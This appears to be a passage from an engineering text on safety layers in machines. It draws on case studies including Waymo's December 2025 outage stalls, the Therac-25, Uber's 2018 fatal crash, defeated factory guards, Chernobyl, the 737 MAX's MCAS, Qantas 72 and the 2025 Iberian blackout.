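A graded response avoids many stops. If a robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second for a 4-metre stretch beside an occupied workbench, it loses just over five seconds, whereas if it stops until the worker leaves, it may lose an hour. The layer can also act as late as possible, as the F-16's ground collision system does to avoid interfering with the pilot.

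The designer also has to consider what the primary controller will do when it regains control. If it still has the plan that caused the intervention, it will probably cause another. A sensible rule is to make the controller replan first and, after, say, three interventions in the same place, to send the robot elsewhere or call a person if someone is available to respond.

### The San Francisco power cut

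On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark while Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

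Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first traffic lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car, and stood still for at least 53 hours in total. Over 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark traffic lights, and Waymo says the total may include ordinary traffic jams.

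People had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*). City records show that first responders moved at least four. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The city's transport agency described the effect on emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

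- A Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold ten minutes later.
- Firefighters at the substation itself had to move a car before more crews could get in.
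- Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes.
- Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, and one vehicle lost 41 minutes.

The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to write everything down. It also warns that nobody can fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. The substation incident happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain it.

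### Why so many cars waited at once

A group of remote workers can seem to have plenty of spare capacity until shortly before it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that ten workers are free to answer requests from cars at dark traffic lights, and each request takes 30 seconds. They can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, the cars barely wait. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait 15 minutes. Waymo said at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that about 70 people were on duty for its whole global fleet at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

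The power cut was a common-cause failure. It made many cars need help at once, and SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that Waymo told the hearing the same surge also delayed answers on the hotline. So the cars' way of resolving doubt failed at the same time as the city's way of getting a stuck car moved. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, a reprint of the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s investigation, counts five text messages in three hours.

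Some cars were also blocking each other. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some cars may have to move before others can. Remote workers who deal with one car at a time could easily miss this.

Waymo says it now gets an alert when requests for help from its cars rise suddenly, and can mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help, but requests increase as the fleet grows, and an earthquake could produce far more of them than a power cut.

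The cars also needed a rule for what to do when nobody answered. After 30 seconds, for example, a car could cross slowly if its own sensors showed the junction was clear, or pull over if they didn't. Crossing without confirmation could cause a crash, but waiting could also harm people, such as the patient expecting the ambulance, and the car's sensors can't measure that risk.

### Later stoppages and the crash record

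Waymo's cars have stalled in groups since then. Dozens got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Several stalled on flooded streets in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that spring after some drove into floodwater. A car programmed to avoid water more strictly will also stop more often for harmless puddles, so some of these stalls may be a side effect of fixing the more dangerous fault.

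*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo also publishes data showing its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. If that is right, the benefit could easily outweigh many hours of blocked traffic. But the data are Waymo's own, and crash statistics don't include the harm done when a blocked road delays an ambulance.

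### What to record besides collisions

In the cafeteria, the reactive planner had a perfect safety record and could not cross a busy room. Anyone judging a safety layer therefore needs to record how much work it prevents:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | A trigger that is too sensitive | Missed hazards, which also keep the number low |
| Time stopped | Long waits and chattering | One very long stop, if only the average is reported |
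| Tasks abandoned | Deadlocks and impossible routes | Difficult jobs that staff no longer give the robot |
| Requests for help | Dependence on people | A short surge, if the figure is a daily total |

California already requires robotaxi companies to count stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. This is useful, but a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo also objects that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. San Francisco wants the duration and location of every stop as well as the number. That seems reasonable, because a car stuck outside a fire station matters much more than one stuck on a quiet side street.

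These measures mean little without a record of the conditions at the time. A robot that stops twice an hour in an empty warehouse may stop constantly during a shift change, so its designer should also record how many people are nearby. For requests for help, the most useful figures are the largest number waiting at once and the longest wait for an answer. A daily average for 20 December would include the quiet hours before 5 p.m. and make the evening look much better than it was.

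## Keeping the layer from being switched off or replaced

People have a reason to bypass or remove a safety layer that interrupts their work. A machine operator may bridge a guard switch to save a few minutes, or an engineer may leave a mechanical lock out of the next model because the software already makes the same check. The machine usually runs normally afterwards, so people may not notice the loss until the hazard appears. Operators at Chernobyl had disabled several protections before the 1986 explosion.

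### The locks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. According to lecture slides by Feitelson, hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. In electron mode, the machine sent a weak beam of electrons into the patient, and magnets spread it over the treated area. In X-ray mode, a far stronger beam hit a metal target, which converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

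Earlier machines of this kind had electromechanical locks that prevented treatment unless the turntable was in the correct position. The Therac-25 replaced them with software checks, as Wikipedia's article *Therac-25* describes. It still had some interlocks, and *Therac-25 software development and design* mentions a system meant to cut the power after a hardware malfunction. But no separate circuit protected patients from errors in the software itself, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) points out.

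One of these errors depended on timing. If an operator selected X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electron mode within eight seconds, the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in the way. A practised operator who typed quickly was more likely to trigger the fault than a slow tester.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six known patients, some of whom died. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software is incomplete.

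The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore a poor guide to how safe its software was. Suppose a program sets up an overdose once in 10,000 treatments and an interlock stops 999 out of 1,000 of them. Hospitals would see one overdose in ten million treatments and might reasonably think the program was excellent. If the next model reuses the program without the interlock, it will give one overdose in 10,000 treatments. Counting how often the interlock acted would have revealed the problem in advance.

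Repairing faults one at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe. The manufacturer modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, but Leveson and Turner describe an overdose on the modified machine that December. A second software fault could turn on the beam while the machine was set to position the patient with a light, when neither the target nor the spreading magnets were in use. A mechanical lock on the turntable could have protected against both faults, because it would work regardless of why the turntable was in the wrong place.

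A safety interlock is of little use if the program it guards against can disable it. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### How Uber's test car lost its protections

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US accident investigators' final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), describes three protections that Uber had removed or weakened.

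The first was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

The second was hard braking by Uber's own software. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very rapid increase in braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and look for another path, and to give the human operator a chance to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard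 braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The third was a second employee in the car. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. It argued that a new tablet had made recording simpler.

The car's data show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
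|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
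| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped much. Uber's software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If it had started increasing the braking at that rate 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard after a 0.3-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 19 mph.

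An earlier alert would probably also have come too late, since a driver may need 1.5 seconds to react. The system therefore depended on the operator already watching the road. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. According to streaming service records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

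The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. People who supervise automation that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Uber had cameras that could have shown operators doing this, but it rarely checked the recordings.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Attentive operators may have hidden the software's weakness, just as the interlocks on the Therac-20 hid faults in its software.

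The NTSB's preliminary report, from May 2018, differs from the final one in some details and makes Uber's design seem simpler than it was. It puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. It also includes Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and says that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report describes a one-second delay followed by limited braking in some cases, and an alert that sounded far too late.

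### What Volvo's braking might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

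These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was testing its own product. The system was also designed to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and 1.4 seconds before impact the car was travelling slightly faster than that. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Leaving Volvo's system on would very likely have made the crash less severe and might well have prevented it.

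Uber had solved the technical obstacles by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority, and Volvo's system now stayed on. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car can wait longer before braking. The result is weak evidence of how often the same software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

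### Surveys of defeated machine guards

Factory workers defeat safety layers more often than designers remove them. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the problem for HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. They used two questionnaires because inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms of interest would have been impractical.

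In the first survey, 940 people were asked to estimate what share of protective devices were defeated, permanently or temporarily. About 65 percent of the respondents were inspectors or workplace safety specialists. The average estimate was just under 37 percent, according to the full report, available from HVBG's successor, DGUV. Safety specialists employed by the firms put it lower, at just under a third.

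Later publications often treat this estimate as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) says that the study "has shown" that around 37 percent of devices are defeated. The original English press release, on DGUV's site, applies the figure to machines instead of devices. The study is good evidence that experts thought the problem was common, but it doesn't establish the true rate.

The second questionnaire covered 202 machines that inspectors had found with defeated protection or that workers had pointed out. This sample can't show how common the practice is, and it probably contains too many obvious cases, such as a missing switch, and too few changes hidden in software. It is more useful for explaining why people do it:

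- For 30 to 40 percent of the machines with protection defeated for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the job otherwise.
- Defeating the protection took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases needed no special tool or key.
- Where workers had defeated a device for a particular task, they left it defeated during automatic running in 69 percent of cases.
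- In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown how to do it.

Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers suggest that operators start to consider a machine harmless after working on it many times without an accident. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines, although defeated protection may not have caused all of them.

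DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a later online survey of 839 people across all industries, mostly safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a defeated device, 17.2 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently. In wood and metalworking, the figure was 29.6 percent.

The earlier survey estimated the share of devices defeated and the later one the share of machines, but this doesn't explain the later survey's lower figure, because the share of machines is usually higher. If every machine has four devices and somebody defeats one device on a quarter of the machines, only about 6 percent of the devices are defeated. The problem may have become less common, as 57 percent of respondents believed. But both figures are opinions, and the later survey recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so the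 apparent fall is weak evidence.

Managers' tolerance seems to matter. Respondents who knew of a case that a manager had tolerated estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 percent for those whose managers did not tolerate it. Some of this gap may arise because people who know of one such case also know of more of the others.

### Removing the reason to defeat it

Suppose a machine jams ten times in a shift and its guard adds two minutes to each repair. The operator loses 20 minutes every shift, so spending 12 minutes defeating the guard saves time on the first day. Reducing the number of jams or making the guard faster to open would weaken that incentive, but warning posters will do little.

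In the later survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat protection, and 52 percent named setting up. A worker doing either job may have to watch the machine move with the guard open. The manufacturer can provide a mode for this in which the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a button. A window or camera may be enough if the worker only needs to see the tool. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article written with German accident insurers, also attributes most defeated devices to protection that does not suit the way people have to operate the machine.

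False activations need the same attention. Uber reasonably feared needless braking, but the delay it added to prevent this also delayed braking in real emergencies. It could have kept Volvo's system running as an independent check while improving its own detection, as it did after the crash.

### Making bypasses difficult and visible

An older European standard for guard interlocks, EN 1088, required that nobody be able to defeat them by hand or with an easily available object, such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. A 2005 draft amendment added spare actuators and common tools, such as screwdrivers and pliers, to these objects. In the inspected factories, people often unscrewed the metal tongue that a guard door pushes into its switch and left it in the switch. The machine then ran as if the door were always closed.

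The newer international standard, ISO 14119, classifies switches partly by how many different codes their actuators can have. A highly coded switch may respond only to the electronic tag supplied with it. The installer also has to fasten the tag so that a worker cannot simply unscrew it from the door. Coding does not stop somebody from bridging the wires, and workers have a strong reason to try this if they can't do the job with the guard closed.

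The control system can sometimes detect a defeated guard switch. If a worker has loaded fifty parts by hand but the guard door has apparently never opened, somebody has probably defeated the switch. A simple test is to require the worker to open and close the door before the first cycle of each shift. The machine should show a visible warning whenever a protection is off, because the next worker may not know. In the 2006 study, 5 percent of operators did not know that their machine had a defeated device.

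A record of overrides is useful only if somebody reads it. The firm should also record how often the layer acts correctly. Frequent correct interventions indicate a fault in the primary controller, while frequent overrides suggest that the layer is interfering with normal operation.

### Justifying a removal

Before removing a protection, engineers should have to show which hazards it covers, how often it has acted, and what will do the same job. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. Without that record, an engineer who finds an apparently redundant lock in the drawings may be unable to tell that it compensates for a software error.

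Reviewers also have to consider removals together, because if they consider one change at a time, they can approve each removal on the assumption that the other protections are still there. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own, and at about the same time reduced the number of operators in the car to one. It had a reason for each change, but the first two increased its reliance on the operator, and the third gave the remaining operator more to do. If three independent protections each miss one hazard in ten, only one hazard in a thousand gets past all three. Removing two of them raises that to one in ten.

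### When people need an override

Some overrides are necessary. A technician may have to run a machine with its guard open to find a fault, and a garage may have to switch off a car's emergency braking to test the car on rollers. In an emergency, letting the layer act can be more dangerous than overriding it. A ship's crew may need to keep an overheating engine running because losing power near rocks could sink the ship.

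In the later German survey, 81 percent of respondents said that defeating protection was never tolerable, and 12 percent accepted it in exceptional cases. Others named exceptions in their own words, such as work for which a risk assessment had identified substitute measures. When the official method makes a job impossible, workers will find their own, which may stay in place for years. An approved override that limits speed and switches itself off is usually safer. There is still some reason to forbid all overrides, because one that is easy to use can become routine.

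A factory machine could have a key switch that disables one guard and permits only slow movement while the technician holds a button. The machine should be unable to run automatically until the technician removes the key. An emergency override may have to allow full power, so it needs a loud alarm and a review after every use.

The primary controller must not be able to operate the override itself, but on iRobot's Create 2 the outside program can. A physical key that the program cannot control would prevent this.

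## Checking that the layer cannot cause the accident itself

A safety layer should be hard to remove only if its own actions are safe. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software pulled over after the collision, and manufacturers have recalled vehicles whose emergency braking activated for no reason. A designer therefore has to analyse what harm the layer's brake, valve or motor could do at the wrong moment. Official investigations of a reactor, two types of airliner and a power grid describe several ways a safety layer can cause harm.

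### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station had 211 rods for controlling the reactor's power. The main part of each rod absorbed neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, so inserting the rods into the core normally slowed the reaction. In an emergency, an operator could press a button to insert most of them from above.

Most rods also had a graphite section below the absorber. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite kept water from filling the space the absorber had left. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so moving the rod had a larger effect on the power, which helped with everyday control.

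The graphite was shorter than the core, however. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the UN nuclear agency's revised account, gives the dimensions. The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. An emergency shutdown from this position had three effects:

1. The absorber entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there.
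2. The graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Fewer neutrons were absorbed there, so the reaction in the lower core sped up.
3. The absorber reached the lower core only several seconds later. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to fill the bottom of the channel, and full insertion took 18.

The slowdown at the top could not offset the speed-up at the bottom, because the core was so large that its halves were running almost independently that night.

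How dangerous this was depended on how many rods were fully raised. A partly lowered rod has already pushed the water out of the bottom, and its absorber is far enough in to slow the reaction as soon as it moves. Operators had a measure of this, the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, gives the results of calculations made after the accident:

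| Rods in reserve | Effect of the emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Slows the reaction strongly |
| About 15 | Slows it only weakly in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during an electricity failure. The regional grid controller had asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power. Then its power fell almost to zero. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to raise more control rods to reach even 200 megawatts, well below the planned 700. A later calculation put the control-rod reserve just before the test at 8 rods, below the required minimum of 15.

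The operators probably didn't know this figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They thought of the minimum as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that a low reserve could make the shutdown dangerous. The low reserve also made the reactor more sensitive to steam. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so boiling raised the power, which caused more boiling.

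An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40. The commission could not establish why, since the instruments showed nothing that required it. Alarms for excessive power came three seconds later. Calculations suggest that the power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, enough to burst fuel channels and jam the rods about halfway down.

The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. The IAEA is more cautious, saying that nobody knows for certain what began the surge, but that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It also says that the rules allowed the operators to switch off most of the protections they disabled, and it believes that switching off the emergency cooling did not affect the accident.

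Engineers had found the fault more than two years earlier, during 1983 start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer wrote to the other plants and promised changes, but nobody made them, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The IAEA was told that Soviet engineers later corrected several weaknesses. New rods left no column of water at the bottom. Full insertion took 12 seconds instead of 18, and 24 additional rods could act within 2.5 seconds. The minimum reserve rose to 30 rods, and a display in the control room showed the current reserve. Extra fixed absorbers made the reactor less sensitive to steam.

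### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. When the plane's nose was high, the engines produced extra lift that made the control column feel too light. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), officially to correct the feel of the column. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) became too large while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It worked like a safety layer because a measurement triggered it and it could act against the pilot.

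In the original design, MCAS acted only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high acceleration, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing also removed the acceleration condition, because a slow aircraft can approach a stall without much acceleration. A single angle-of-attack sensor could then activate MCAS, although the aircraft had two.

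The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation. At 0.27 degrees per second, one activation lasted about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Two uncorrected activations could use up nearly all of the tail's nose-down movement.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. In the real aircraft, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column.

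Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The previous evening, another crew on the same aircraft had faced the same fault, switched off the tail's electric motor and landed safely.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346. By then Boeing had told airlines about the fault and the motor switches. The crew switched the motor off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

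The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing made these changes:

| Weakness | Correction |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
| It started again after the pilots had corrected it | It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Its movements could add up | It can never move the tail so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column |
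| Pilots did not know about it | Manuals describe it, and pilots train for the failure in a simulator |

Comparing the two sensors would probably have been enough to prevent both crashes. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The other corrections protect against errors a comparison might miss, such as the same fault in both sensors.

### Qantas Flight 72

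Several sensors do not solve the problem if the software combines their readings badly. The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had three separate units measuring the angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport accident investigators (ATSB), explains how a fault in one unit still made the aircraft dive.

The flight control computers compared all three values but normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false reading, or *spike*. But if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value, they could use the spike as a valid reading.

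Unit 1 began sending spikes while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. The unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, so an altitude, for example, might be labelled as an angle. Two minutes later, the computers responded to a false high angle of attack by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

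According to the ATSB, the designers' checks in 1991 and 1992 included peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. None revealed the gap, because the designers had not fully considered that a unit might send frequent spikes. The unit's own self-tests were not designed to detect that fault either, so the unit marked the false angles as valid. Airbus later redesigned the software so that, according to the ATSB, wrong data from any one of the three units cannot affect it.

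This was the only such accident in more than 28 million flight hours. The certification rules allow roughly one failure of this severity in ten million flight hours, and the ATSB judged the observed rate acceptable. But a single event is too little evidence to confirm that the design met the limit, since the true rate could be as high as one in five million.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Protection systems disconnected many generators because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection tended to raise it further. These systems were not faulty in the way that the A330's filter was.

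The voltage of an electricity grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between equipment on the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and many generators absorb it, which lowers the voltage. A generator has a protective relay that disconnects it when the voltage gets high enough to damage its equipment. If the generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage for its neighbours.

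ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary of the findings from the association of European grid operators, gives three main losses:

| Time | Power lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces, including Segovia and Seville |

The three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts. Two seconds after the last one, the peninsula's grid lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the total loss of demand was 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, and restoring supply took up to 16 hours.

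As a simplified example, suppose that each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt, and that the generators are set to disconnect at 440, 441, 442 kilovolts and so on. If the voltage reaches 440, one generator disconnects and raises it to 441, which disconnects another, until none are left. If the settings are 2 kilovolts apart, only one generator disconnects. But higher settings expose equipment to higher voltages, so a grid operator can't just choose a very high limit.

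ENTSO-E partly blames protection settings, reporting that many "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". It also points to the narrow margin in Spain between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation, which could reach 435 kilovolts, and the voltage at which generators disconnected. In Portugal the normal limit was 420 kilovolts.

But ENTSO-E found no single root cause, and it listed several causes besides the settings. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and conventional power stations controlled voltage less effectively than the grid needed. Operators had to manually connect the equipment that absorbs surplus reactive power, and about 42 percent of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. The panel also had incomplete data, and pv magazine reports that the panel could not determine why some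 generators had disconnected. A setting that matched the rules may also have contributed, if the rules did not suit the grid.

When generators disconnect, a grid has too little power and its frequency falls. Another protection then automatically cuts off some customers to restore the balance. ENTSO-E says this protection activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It probably made the voltage problem worse, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines.

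### Features the cases share

| Feature | Chernobyl | MCAS | Qantas 72 | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action was harmful even with correct measurements | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One faulty sensor was enough | No | Yes | Yes, despite three units | No |
| Too much authority | No | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Repeated action | No | Yes | Two pitch-downs | No, each generator disconnected once |
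| Operators could not see what the layer was doing or might do | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Many units acted alike | Yes, the rods moved together | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. For example, a nose-down command strong enough to throw people against the ceiling may be justified in a real stall. Whether the A330's computers had too much authority therefore depends on what else could have prevented a stall.

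The top row matters most for choosing a remedy. Better sensors would have prevented the two MCAS crashes and the Qantas accident, because those aircraft were not close to a stall. They would not have helped at Chernobyl, where the rods did what the operator commanded, or in Spain, where the voltage really was too high. The designers in those two cases needed to change the action or keep the system out of conditions where it did harm.

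### Testing the layer's actions

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such hazards before an accident. Analysts consider what happens if a controller gives a command when it shouldn't, fails to give one when it should, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The method suits safety layers well, though it was not made specifically for them.

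A safety layer that brakes a warehouse robot can cause an accident by braking too hard. Suppose the robot carries a tall crate on a base 0.6 metres long, with the centre of gravity in the middle and 1 metre above the floor. The crate starts to tip if the robot slows faster than 0.3/1.0 times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 2.9 metres per second squared. If the layer brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the crate may fall on the person the robot is stopping for. Braking at 2.5 would keep the crate upright, but from 2 metres per second the robot would need 80 centimetres to stop instead of 40, so the layer would have to start braking earlier. The layer could also cause harm by releasing the brake too soon on a ramp.

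The designer has to ask these questions for every state the machine can reach, including states that the rules forbid but nothing prevents. At Chernobyl the shutdown was dangerous mainly when the reserve was below its permitted minimum, and nothing in the reactor stopped the operators from running it in that state. Noticing that a variable such as load height matters is harder than running the tests. Five load heights, four speeds, three slopes and two floor surfaces make only 120 combinations, which a computer can simulate in minutes.

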